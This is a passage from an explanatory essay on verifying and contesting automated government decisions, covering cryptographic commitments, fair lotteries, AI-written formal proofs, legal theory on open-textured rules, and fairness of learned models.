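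As with the coloured balls, a zero-knowledge proof leaves a tiny chance that the prover cheated. A greater limitation is that a proof of P(x) = y covers only one decision. It does not show that the program will treat the next claimant properly, which is a matter for verification. It also does not show that the data are true. The father whose bank feed failed would receive a valid proof that the announced program, given a balance of €14,000, refuses the claim. The proof would help him only if the agency also gave him the opening key to B, so that he could see the old balance and dispute it.

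### Random numbers that nobody can rig

Some decisions deliberately involve chance. A tax authority may pick some audits at random so that evaders can't predict them, and a lottery can decide who gets a scarce benefit when people have equal claims to it. But almost any result of a random process looks legitimate. A corrupt official could rerun the program until a friend's name came up, which is practical because a computer can make thousands or millions of draws in a few minutes.

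Kroll and colleagues recommend replacing all the program's random choices with a single seed, a short random number from which the program calculates the others by a fixed procedure. Anyone who has the seed can then repeat the draw exactly. Choosing the seed remains a problem. An employee of the US Multi-State Lottery Association installed software on the computer that controlled a draw, used it to buy winning tickets, and was sentenced to ten years in prison. Physical draws can be biased even without fraud. The American draft lottery of 1969, which selected men by birthday, was biased by month of birth.

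A safer method is to combine numbers from several organizations that don't trust one another. Suppose the seed is a single digit, and an agency, a charity and a newspaper choose 7, 4 and 8. These add up to 19, and the last digit, 9, is the seed. If at least one of the three chooses at random and independently of the others, every seed from 0 to 9 is equally likely. But if the newspaper hears the other two numbers before choosing, it can produce any seed it likes. All three must therefore publish commitments to their numbers before any number is revealed. They also need a rule for what happens if one of them refuses to open its commitment, because otherwise a participant that disliked the result could force another draw.

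Even with a fair seed, an official might cheat by reordering the cases, since the order can determine which case gets which random number. The agency can prevent this by committing to the order in advance, or by mixing something unique to each application into that application's random number.

### The diversity visa lottery

The US diversity visa lottery offers permanent residence to 50,000 people a year from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. As Kroll and colleagues describe the process, the State Department groups applicants by country of birth and assigns the countries to six regions. A computer then randomly orders the applicants in each group. The Attorney General calculates how many people to accept from each region using a formula based on recent immigration, and the department takes that many from the top of the lists. Officials screen these winners and give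 visas to those who are eligible. In some years, the department selects extra winners because some of the first drop out or fail the screening.

Applicants have long suspected that the government favours certain people. Winners may therefore face reprisals at home from people who think that a visa is a reward for secretly helping the United States. The 2012 lottery also initially produced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management, according to Kroll and colleagues, who cite an October 2011 memorandum by the State Department's deputy inspector general.

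Publishing everything would not solve these problems. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who ran it again would get different winners. Many applicants also don't want others to know they applied. The department could publish anonymous record numbers instead of names, but after the draw it could cheat by assigning the winning numbers to people it favoured.

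Kroll and colleagues propose a redesign that uses all the techniques described so far.

| What the department does | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| Publishes a commitment to the source code well before the draw | Rewriting the program to suit particular applicants |
| Publishes a commitment to all the application data | Altering applications after the draw |
| Combines a number it committed to earlier with numbers from a public ceremony or independent organisations | Choosing the winners by choosing the seed |
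| Publishes a zero-knowledge proof with the results | Announcing winners that the committed program did not select |
| Opens the source code to an oversight body | Using a program that departs from the statute |

Only the last step might have revealed the programming errors of 2012. If the department had committed to the faulty program, the zero-knowledge proof would have correctly shown that this program produced the announced results.

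Errors in a lottery program can be hard to see from the results. Suppose a program shuffles three applicants by going through each position in turn and swapping the person there with the person in a randomly chosen position. It makes three choices with three possibilities each, so it can run in 27 equally likely ways. But three people can be ordered in six ways, and 27 isn't divisible by six. Some orders must therefore be more likely than others, although any one list looks random. The program should instead choose only from the current position and those after it, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equally likely runs, one for each order. An auditor who tries to prove that all orders are equally likely will find the error at once.

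The redesign also leaves the department able to invent applicants. Suppose a region has a million real applicants and 10,000 places, and the department secretly adds 10,000 fictitious people before it commits to the data. It can expect to win

10,000 × 10,000 / 1,010,000 ≈ 99 places,

which it can then give to anyone it likes. The opposite fraud, leaving out real applicants, is easier to detect because they know they applied and can demand evidence that the committed data include them. Nobody will complain on behalf of an invented applicant. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote and suggest that methods from research on secure voting could close it.

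The proof also doesn't cover what happens after the draw. Officials still screen the winners, and if an official illegally rejects an eligible winner, the proof still holds. Kroll and colleagues do not give a full technical analysis of the redesigned lottery or report having built it, so its cost and practical difficulties remain unknown.

### Machine-written proofs

Kroll and colleagues called complete verification expensive but expected its cost to "drop precipitously in the coming decades". Progress was slow for several years. The introduction to *DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark for verification by language models, estimated that verifying code could easily take more than ten times as much human work as writing it. CompCert is a famous verified compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's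 *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

Writing proofs is an unusually good task for language models because their mistakes do little damage. As Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025), a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. People don't need to trust the model or even read the proof, provided they understand the statement it proves.

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the proofs ran to 180 million lines. The libraries already existed and had not been written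 with proof in mind. They came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of random or malformed inputs.

The engineers turned fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test can show that a program did not crash on the inputs it received, while the corresponding theorem states that no input up to 64 megabytes will crash it. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

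The proofs cover only the 239 points at which the tests feed data into the libraries, and they assume a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic announced a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a much more widely used processor family. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a proof about the final machine instructions remains valid even if the compiler that produced them had bugs.

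These results make it much more plausible that a benefits agency could afford to verify its program. Most of the theorems, however, concern crashes, and a program that never crashes can still refuse every claimant. OpenNET describes a better precedent, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression program, follows its written standard, RFC 1950. The specification in that case came from a document that people wrote for other people. But engineers write such standards so that every reader will build compatible software, whereas legislators often leave statutes vague on purpose.

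### Proving which program ran

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces proofs customers can use to verify which language model answered their prompt. The overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). If a model could assess a benefit claim for one cent, an agency with a million claims a year would pay roughly €700,000 to €950,000 with proofs, instead of €10,000. That might be too much for routine use, but the agency could afford it for a sample, or for refusals that claimants dispute. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes the prototype as "intermediate progress".

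Knowing which model was used to refuse a claim would help a claimant who suspected that the agency had quietly switched models, but she still would not know whether the model had applied the statute correctly.

For ordinary programs, engineers have developed zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run any program and produce a proof that they ran it correctly. An agency would need this kind of proof to connect A, B and C. The machine must be free of errors, or it may certify results that the program never produced. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, describes machine-checked proofs that parts of one such machine, SP1, correctly implement the instructions of a RISC-V processor. The program it runs must also be correct. A contributor to zkSecurity's research blog therefore has AI agents write programs for these machines together with proofs that the programs are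 correct. An agency would need both kinds of proof, because a faulty program can produce a wrong decision even when a valid zero-knowledge proof shows that it ran correctly.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Every proof rests on assumptions about the software and hardware that run the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the blogger kirancodes, describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The fuzzing revealed a buffer overflow, a serious memory error, in the Lean runtime, which the program needs to run. The proof was valid, but it did not cover the runtime. The Ethereum Foundation lists what readers of its SP1 proofs still have to trust, including the wording of the theorems and the tools that translate the system into Lean.

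The wording of the statement to be proved is a common source of error. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers written by AI, many with computer-checked proofs. About 38 of 290 checked files did not state the theorem that the paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). This is 13 per cent, in a field where claims are already exact. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that sells help with this, but the mismatched theorems support their argument.

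An official who hears that the benefits program "has been verified" should therefore ask which theorem was proved. For the program that adds up bank accounts, the theorem covers accounts "in the parent's name". Suppose the mother with €11,200 keeps her daughter's €3,000 in an account under her own name. The verified program counts that money and refuses the claim. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the agency ran the announced program on her real data, but the refusal may still be unlawful because the €3,000 belongs to her daughter.

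Kroll and colleagues warn that a verified program's specification may be unlawful or bad policy. They describe several properties that designers could specify in advance and certify, but say that none may be "sufficient on its own to guarantee compliance with a policy regime". They want people to be able to challenge the fairness of decisions afterwards, even if designers have proved that a program has these properties.

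## Arguments from legal theory on writing law as exact rules

Legal philosophers have long argued that no set of general words can settle every case in advance, so better drafting may not be enough to fix a specification that misreads the statute.

### No vehicles in the park

Legal theorists' standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the American law professor Lon Fuller argued about it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. As Schauer explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a pair of roller skates may not be.

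Hart returned to the example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Legal terms have what Hart called open texture, meaning that it is unsettled whether they apply to some cases, however well they work in the rest. Somebody has to decide whether an unsettled case resembles the clear ones closely enough for the term to apply. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because they too use general words that need interpreting.

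COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, gives the example of a woman who rides a scooter into the park. One court might decide that a scooter is a vehicle and fine her, while another might decide that it isn't and let her go. Whether she pays depends on that choice. Once they have made it, both courts reason in the same way, and a computer could do this part for either of them.

Hart thought that a more detailed rule would not help, even as an ideal. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they have no settled aim for the ones they miss. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and a child brings an electric toy car. The people who made the rule decided that a quiet park mattered more than the convenience of motorists. They never decided whether it mattered more than a child's fun, so there is no decision to find in their words.

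Hart conceded that a rule could cover everything if the world had a limited number of features and legislators knew them all. A program can have an answer ready for every possible version of an online form, but claimants also differ in ways the form doesn't ask about. Suppose two mothers submit identical forms reporting €11,200, but €3,000 of one mother's money belongs to her daughter. Any program using only these forms will give both mothers the same answer. If the law treats them differently, one of them will get the wrong answer, however well the programmer wrote the program.

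Legislators can also fix the meaning of a word in advance, for example by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. A rule against vehicles is then predictable, but it also bans motorized toy cars and mobility scooters. Hart described this as settling questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Every "if" statement in software that decides benefits claims fixes a meaning in the same way.

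Fuller imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in a park that bans vehicles, as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but keeping it out would do nothing for peace and quiet. According to Schauer, Fuller insisted that the words of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by themselves. That is hard to believe for the thousands of ordinary cars the rule keeps out. But the example is still a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, because a designer can't mark off the inputs to which the words clearly apply and assume that the program will be right about all of them. Memorial trucks are too rare to matter to someone who would be satisfied with a low error rate.

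### Rules, standards and deliberate vagueness

To lawyers, a speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions is a standard. The American law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to make than standards but less to interpret.

Hart explained why legislators sometimes choose standards over exact rules. The law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care, which means preventing serious harm without sacrificing too much else. Stopping to look and listen at a crossing usually delays a driver only briefly, but even a brief delay may do great harm if a passenger is bleeding to death. There are too many such circumstances to list in a rule. Legislators can also take a middle course, in which a statute sets a vague requirement, such as a "safe system" of work, and an agency studies each industry before writing precise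 rules.

Legislators also have political reasons to be vague. In the last part of "Accountable Algorithms", Kroll and colleagues list several and warn computer scientists not to expect a complete specification. A bill may only get a majority if it leaves out details its supporters disagree about. Its drafters may worry about situations they haven't thought of, or they may know the situations but not the best solution, and want agencies and courts to try several. Precise laws can also become outdated. A common American example is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, whose detailed provisions suited a time when people kept most of their records on their own computers.

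Suppose half the supporters of the savings statute wanted to count children's money and the other half didn't, and they agreed on the word "savings" because each side hoped to win in court. The legislature then had no shared meaning of "savings" for a programmer to find.

Ethical policies are often vaguer than statutes. In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson consider a rule to avoid violence where possible, which leaves unclear whether shouting at someone or holding someone back counts as violence. They argue that people can only tell whether somebody is following a rule by reference to a community that shares it, and that ethical rules may have no agreed community. By contrast, a claimant who disputes the meaning of "savings" can go to a tribunal.

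### What happens when programmers fill the gaps

Someone has to choose whether the program counts the daughter's money as "savings", leaves it out or sends the claim to a person, even if no court has decided what the word means. Kroll and colleagues argue that legislators should not leave such choices to programmers, who are unlikely to know much about the policy and whom voters can't hold responsible. A programmer's choice also affects everyone the system deals with for as long as the agency uses the software.

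They recommend that agencies publish guidance for developers, and that legislators set narrow, provable requirements within a broad standard. They also suggest giving software an expiry date, so that somebody has to reconsider it. But they don't expect these measures to remove the ambiguity. They mainly advise computer scientists to make systems reviewable as well as compliant with a specification, so that courts can go on settling doubtful questions after the decision.

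This is good advice, but review is slow. If the program refuses 40 parents a week because of their children's money, and a case takes two years to reach a judgment, the agency will have refused more than 4,000 parents by then. Human caseworkers would probably have disagreed with one another about these claims, and their disagreement would have alerted somebody to the problem, which is harder to notice when a program always gives the same answer.

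American discrimination law can also make it illegal to correct results afterwards. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer may not do this without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination. The court did not object to designing a test to be fair before anyone takes it. Kroll and colleagues conclude that designing for equal treatment from the start is the safest course, so their argument for later review does not count against compliance by design.

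### A logic with exceptions and priorities

Defeasible deontic logic is a good answer to critics of coded law, who often complain that code is too rigid to deal with legal exceptions. The logic is "deontic" because it deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" because a new fact can defeat a conclusion that would otherwise hold.

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, illustrate the logic with a traffic law that prohibits U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. A programmer could write this as a single condition, but would have to rewrite the condition whenever the legislature added an exception, and after a few exceptions to exceptions it would be hard to compare the code with the statute. In defeasible deontic logic, each provision has its own rule:

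```
r1: at traffic lights        => obligation not to make a U-turn
r2: "U-turn permitted" sign  => permission to make a U-turn
```

Suppose the law also lets a police officer prohibit U-turns despite the sign. The programmer leaves the first two rules alone and adds a third rule and a priority:

```
r3: officer prohibits U-turns  => obligation not to make a U-turn
r3 > r2
```

A computer can derive an obligation only if the conditions of at least one obligation rule are met. It then checks that every conflicting rule either does not apply or is overridden by an obligation rule with higher priority.

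| Facts at the junction | Rules that apply | Is a U-turn illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | r1 | Yes, because no rule opposes r1 |
| Traffic lights and sign | r1, r2 | No, because r2 opposes r1 and nothing defeats r2 |
| Traffic lights, sign and officer | r1, r2, r3 | Yes, because r3 defeats r2 |

The logic can also represent what happens after someone breaks the law. The expression

no U-turn ⊗ pay a fine

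means that the driver's duty is not to make the turn, and that a driver who makes it anyway has a duty to pay the fine. Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, has a similar way of writing general rules and exceptions.

The savings statute could work the same way. One rule would count any money in the parent's name as savings. A second rule, with higher priority, would exclude money she holds for a child. The mother would then get her benefit, provided that "holds €3,000 for a child" is among the facts.

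But Cristani and colleagues define facts as "indisputable statements", and the agency may well dispute this one. The account is in the mother's name, and last winter she borrowed €200 from it to repair her car, so it is unclear whether she was still holding the money for her daughter. A programmer could add a rule that defines "holds for a child", but somebody would have to apply the rule's new terms, such as "repaid", to her bank statement. The traffic law has the same weakness, because the logic can't determine whether a road worker's hand-painted board counts as a "U-turn permitted" sign.

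Somebody also has to decide which rules take priority. If two statutes conflict, lawyers may disagree about which one prevails, and a programmer who ranks one above the other by writing r3 > r2 has taken a side. Denvir, Fletcher and colleagues recall in *The Devil in the Detail* that some enthusiasts in the 1980s expected computers to be better than people at tracing chains of legal consequences. They agree that the idea is simple in principle, but it needs an agreed interpretation of the law to start from. Defeasible deontic logic is very good at tracing the consequences of an interpretation, but people still have to choose the interpretation.

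### Preventing violations or punishing them

Researchers who study multi-agent systems (groups of interacting programs or robots) distinguish two ways of imposing a norm. Regimentation makes it impossible to violate the norm, as when a turnstile opens only for passengers with tickets. Enforcement leaves violation possible but detects and punishes it, as a ticket inspector does. Ceci and Bianculli, in *Beyond the Digital Judge*, observe that designers of autonomous systems tend to make prohibited actions unavailable.

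Enforcement can't guarantee compliance. Ceci and Bianculli give the example of a bus on which the fine for travelling without a ticket is €10 and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent. The average cost of cheating is then

€10 × 0.10 = €1,

so a passenger who cares only about money will cheat whenever a ticket costs more than €1. A higher fine would deter more people, but some would still forget to buy a ticket. Even an inspector who caught everybody could guarantee only that each violation had consequences.

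Regimentation can strictly guarantee, for instance, that a program never refuses a parent with less than €10,000, but the guarantee covers only what the software controls. Suppose the law requires caseworkers to consider hardship before they refuse a claim, and the agency disables the "refuse" button until they have filled in a box about hardship. The agency can prove that the box is never empty, but a caseworker in a hurry will type "n/a". To find out whether anybody considered hardship, a supervisor has to read some of the files, which is enforcement rather than regimentation.

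Regimentation also makes a misreading of the law harder to correct. If the agency relies on enforcement, a caseworker who thinks the daughter's money shouldn't count can pay the mother and defend the decision later, but she can't do that if the software blocks the payment. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, a chapter by Tasioulas based on a 2021 lecture, describes a more extreme case, in which a car stops working when its owner misses a payment, even if the owner has a good legal excuse. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this "technological management", because it removes people's choices instead of giving them rules to follow.

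Mireille Hildebrandt, the lawyer and philosopher who led COHUBICOL, draws a related distinction between "legal by design" and "legal protection by design" in *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* (2020). The first means translating legal norms into technology to secure compliance. The second means designing technology to preserve people's legal protections, especially their ability to contest a decision in court. Hildebrandt objects that a norm nobody can disobey or contest no longer works as law.

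For the mother, legal protection by design might mean a letter that shows which balances the program counted and how to appeal, a caseworker who can suspend the refusal, and a tribunal that can reverse it. Regimentation suits some of these protections well. The agency can prove that its software never sends a refusal without the list of balances and the appeal instructions, which is much easier than proving that every refusal is right. But this guarantees only that claimants get the means to contest a decision, and many will be too ill, busy or frightened to use them.

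### Algorithms as judges

Tasioulas considers a bolder proposal, to let algorithms replace judges, and focuses on consistency, the advantage its supporters stress most. Human judges can be extremely inconsistent. A study of the American asylum system, which assigned cases to judges at random, found that one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that "what matters is the result, not the process", so an AI judge would be good enough if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do.

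Tasioulas replies that a decision may conform to the law even if no one followed the law to reach it. A well-known image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow. A learned model might similarly refuse the right claimants based on factors unrelated to the statute. A second program could write a convincing legal justification for each refusal, but the justification would have played no part in the decision.

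This criticism does not apply to the two-line savings rule, where the comparison with €10,000 is both the cause of the refusal and the legal reason for it. But Tasioulas also argues that a judge should be answerable for each decision, meaning that the judge has considered the case and is prepared to stand behind the result. Neither a learned model nor a written rule can do that. The people who designed and bought the system are answerable for it in general, but none of them looked at the mother's claim and judged that she should get nothing. Tasioulas adds that a trial is valuable as an exchange, in which the parties argue about the law and the judge gives reasons that show they were heard.

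If compliance means only that decisions satisfy the law, an algorithm could comply perfectly and still lack what Tasioulas values in human decisions. But a court that reviews how an official decided may find even a correct refusal unlawful if nobody considered what the claimant had to say. Tasioulas's argument is weaker for routine claims than for the appeal courts he has in mind, because a caseworker with ninety seconds per file is not very answerable either. He also leaves open how much accuracy would be worth giving up for a human decision.

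### When perfect compliance goes wrong

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that a system that applied a law perfectly to everybody could be harmful, because legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that the police would catch few offenders and overlook minor offences. In an earlier experiment, they found that an automated system could issue a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets in a one-hour trip. The route normally had at most two police cars on it, and often none.

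The law also excuses some violations through the necessity defence, which for many offences protects people who break the law to prevent a greater harm, for instance by speeding to get someone to hospital. A speed camera records the driver's speed but not the reason for it. Hartzog and colleagues therefore propose that whenever a government automates one stage of law enforcement, it should keep or add human judgment at a later stage. For example, people should review the evidence when cameras detect offences and hear the appeals when software decides who is guilty.

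The argument from leniency is less convincing than the argument from necessity. Police may be lenient with some groups and strict with others, and Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that automation can reduce this bias. A legislature could also deal with the 500 tickets by changing the law, for example by limiting tickets to one per trip or tolerating a few kilometres per hour over the limit. Everyone would then get the same leniency. The necessity defence is harder to automate because nobody can list every emergency.

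Excessive enforcement is also a danger mainly when the state takes something from people. Few people would object if an agency always met its duty to pay eligible parents on time, but they might well object if it used its right to reclaim every €3 overpayment.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, discuss machines that refuse their users' orders. In one example, a passenger tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because the street is empty and nobody is watching, and the taxi refuses. In another, the passenger needs to get to hospital, the taxi still refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. Slavkovik and colleagues think users should be able to override a refusal based on illegality if they understand that they are breaking the law and accept liability, but should not be able to override a refusal that protects other people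 from harm. This is a position paper, and they have not yet built such a machine.

The hospital trip may not be a violation. If the law recognises necessity, a programmer could add an emergency exception to the U-turn rules, with priority over r1, and the taxi could make the turn legally. Ceci and Bianculli note that many apparent breaches are disputes about interpretation, in which people believe that the purpose of a law excludes their case. The error in these cases is in the specification, so they don't show that compliance can be wrong. But "emergency" is as open-textured as "vehicle", so someone would still have to tell the taxi whether a passenger with a broken wrist qualifies.

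Other breaches are deliberate. Ceci and Bianculli describe a doctor who broke a law against euthanasia and confessed in public so that the courts would reconsider it. They criticise software that treats such a person like any other offender. People may sometimes be right to break the law for moral reasons, but a benefits agency is different because its power over claimants comes from the statute. A caseworker who thinks the €10,000 limit is cruel can use whatever discretion the law allows or campaign for a higher limit, but letting her ignore the limit would also let another caseworker refuse payments that the law requires.

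### Which laws suit exact rules

Marino and Lane reach the opposite conclusion from Hartzog and colleagues and welcome the prospect of fully computational compliance. Their best argument is that an automatic check could run continuously and might catch a violation before it harmed anyone.

They acknowledge a serious difficulty. Their project assumes that compliance has objectively correct answers, and they write that real "gray areas" would jeopardise its value and viability. Hart's argument is a strong reason to expect grey areas. They would even affect the benchmark that Marino and Lane propose, for which experts would label AI systems as compliant or non-compliant. Suppose two equally good experts disagree about 10 per cent of the systems. On those systems, any yes-or-no answer agrees with exactly one of them, so no program's average agreement with the two experts can exceed

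90% + ½ × 10% = 95%.

Automatic checks are still useful when a law has grey areas. For example, a program can continuously check whether a high-risk AI system keeps the logs that the AI Act requires, but it can't determine whether the remaining risk is "acceptable".

Hart offered a test for choosing between rules and standards. Exact rules work well where very few circumstances would make people want a different result. A rule against killing is an example, because its exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly easy to state. Exact rules also work well where having a clear rule matters more than which rule it is, as with the side of the road people drive on. An automated system also needs the facts to reach it in a form nobody disputes. The table applies these tests to some typical provisions of benefits law.

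| Provision | Does it suit an exact rule? |
|---|---|
| Claims must arrive by 31 March | Yes. The choice of date is largely arbitrary and the computer records when a claim arrives. An exception for illness needs a person. |
| Parents with savings of more than €10,000 get nothing | Partly. The comparison is exact, but "savings" has doubtful cases. |
| Every refusal must give reasons and explain how to appeal | Partly. Software can make sure that the text is there, but not that the reasons are adequate. |
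| Claimants must make reasonable efforts to find work | No. Illness, children, transport and the local job market can all change the answer. |

An agency might therefore let its program decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to caseworkers, but this works only if the program can identify the doubtful ones. It would class the mother's claim as clear, because she has €11,200 in her name and the limit is €10,000. Adding a question to the form about whether any of the money belongs to somebody else would help her, but not the next claimant whose circumstances nobody foresaw.

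A safer arrangement is to let the program pay claims by itself but never refuse one. If it flagged 50,000 of a million claims a year for refusal and a caseworker spent twenty minutes on each, the reviews would take about 16,700 hours a year, the work of roughly ten full-time staff. Some parents would still get money they weren't entitled to, but none would lose the benefit before a caseworker could ask whose money it was.

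## The objection that compliance by design assumes written rules, not statistics

If the savings program shouldn't count the daughter's money, a lawyer can point to the line of code that adds it in and dispute that line. A learned model has no such line, and some critics think this defeats compliance by design.

An engineer verifies a program by comparing it with a specification. This works for a written rule, because "savings > 10000" in the program matches a clause in the statute. In the three-weight model that scores claims, no clause matches the weight of 0.8 on changes of address. An engineer can prove that the computer multiplies by 0.8 correctly, but nobody can prove that 0.8 is the right number, because neither the legislature nor any official decided what the number should be.

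The agency might try to supply the missing specification by requiring a fraud model to flag a claim if and only if the claim is fraudulent. This requirement is exact, but no engineer can prove that the program meets it, because the claim form doesn't record whether the claimant is lying. If somebody could write an exact test for fraud that used only the form, the agency would code that test instead of using a model. Agencies turn to learned models mainly where nobody can write such a test.

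*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of learning, and the objection applies to both. Some models imitate people's past judgments, as when software learns to grade essays the way teachers did. In an agency, the closest thing to a specification for such a model is "decide as the caseworkers decided", including their mistakes. Other models predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, rather than a legal decision, and the agency or lender then acts on the prediction.

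In the third part of "Accountable Algorithms", Kroll and colleagues concede that learned models "do not have obvious decision rules fixed by the system's designer" that engineers could verify in the usual way. They reply that policymakers can choose particular properties that reflect their goals, and engineers can certify that a model has them. This works for any property that a second program can check by examining the model, and the agency can use a zero-knowledge proof to avoid revealing the model. Learned models are also compatible with procedural regularity, because a trained model is a fixed list of numbers that the agency can commit to in advance.

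The reply therefore depends on which properties are certified. A certificate is useful if the property is legally relevant and still holds when the system handles real claimants.

### Code-driven and data-driven law

Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, uses "code-driven" for legal norms and policies that people have written as computer code, and "data-driven" for applications such as software that predicts court judgments. COHUBICOL's *Three types of normativity* compares both with ordinary written law. Written law leaves people room to argue about what it means, while code fixes one interpretation that is then very hard to challenge. In a data-driven system, the police may act on a prediction that a man is inclined to crime whether or not it is true, and he may never find out.

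Many real systems combine written rules with statistical models. Hildebrandt gives the example of software that stops benefit payments whenever a model rates fraud as probable, and counts it as code-driven because somebody set the threshold in advance. The line "if score > 1.2: refuse" is a written rule of this kind. An engineer can verify it completely, and a tribunal can ask the official who chose 1.2 to defend the choice. But the engineer has verified only the comparison, not the score, which came from data.

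People also shape the learned part by deciding which inputs the model may use, what kinds of pattern it can represent, exactly what it must predict and how to measure its performance. Hildebrandt lists these as constraints on any learned model. Each choice can change who gets paid, though the people making it probably see it as engineering.

Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes (2018), in *The 'rule of law' implications of data-driven decision-making*, argue that public agencies used to automate norms that people had consciously designed and now increasingly derive the norms from data. They see three challenges to the rule of law, which concern law as a normative, a causative and a moral enterprise. The causative challenge arises, for example, when a mother loses her benefit because people who often move house have committed more fraud in the past. She can only confirm that she moved, whereas if she had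 lost the benefit for having too much in the bank, she could have shown that the money wasn't hers.

Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes conclude that the data-driven approach "leaves no room for effective contestation" (reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Algorithmic Governance*, 2018). That goes too far. Moving house is not a ground for refusal under the savings statute, so the mother can ask a tribunal to make the agency prove a valid ground. Her challenge is at risk only if the agency or the tribunal treats the score as proof.

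*On the Possibility of Normative Contestation of Automated Data-Driven Decisions* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2018) outlines a description the mother could use to make her argument. It would describe the system as if it followed rules, covering the data it used, the norms implicit in its inferences and decisions, the wider consequences, and the people who must answer for it. *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (Hildebrandt, 2018) would go further and oblige developers and lawyers to build adversarial questioning into the software's architecture. Either proposal would help the mother, but neither gives the engineer a specification to verify, because a description of a model in rules is a summary, and a proof about the summary applies to the model only if the two always agree.

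These legal scholars are just as critical of written rules in software. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity* describes law as an argumentative practice rather than the application of "either logic or statistics". On that view, the two-line savings rule has the same basic defect as the learned model. The verification objection is narrower and applies to learned models in particular.

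### Blindness to a forbidden attribute

The easiest property to certify is that a model doesn't use a particular fact, such as the claimant's race. To guarantee this in the strict sense, the engineer only has to show that race isn't among the inputs, because a program can't depend on a value it never reads.

Kroll and colleagues call the approach naive, because of proxies. Some invented figures show why. A city has two districts, and 80 per cent of group A live in the north while 80 per cent of group B live in the south. The model knows the district but not the group, and it refuses 10 per cent of claims from the north and 40 per cent from the south. The refusal rates are

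A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16 per cent  
B: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34 per cent.

The model is provably blind to group membership, and it refuses members of group B more than twice as often.

Removing the proxy as well is difficult. Kroll and colleagues point out that a postcode may also reflect differences in local policy that a lender can legitimately consider. Length of employment is another example they give. Women who leave jobs to have children lower women's average tenure, so an employer who screens for long tenure is partly screening for sex, but tenure may also be informative about the applicant. And a model with a hundred inputs may be able to reconstruct race from many weak clues that no one would think to remove.

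Ignoring group membership can itself cause unfairness. Software that detects fake profiles on a social network may treat unusual names as suspicious. This works tolerably for people of European descent, who mostly choose from a limited stock of names. Many Native Americans have unique names, so the software will wrongly flag more of them. Correcting this requires information about which names come from which culture. Kroll and colleagues take the example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors, whose approach is called fairness through awareness.

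American rules forbid lenders from asking credit applicants about race in most circumstances. A lender can therefore prove that its model does not use race, but may lack the data to find out whether black applicants fare worse under it. Kroll and colleagues note that most of the more sophisticated fairness techniques need data on applicants' race, at least during design, and that using these techniques would require a policy change.

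### Similar treatment for similar people

Dwork and her co-authors require that people who are alike get similar chances. For a benefits model, the condition might be

|P(refuse x) − P(refuse y)| ≤ d(x, y)

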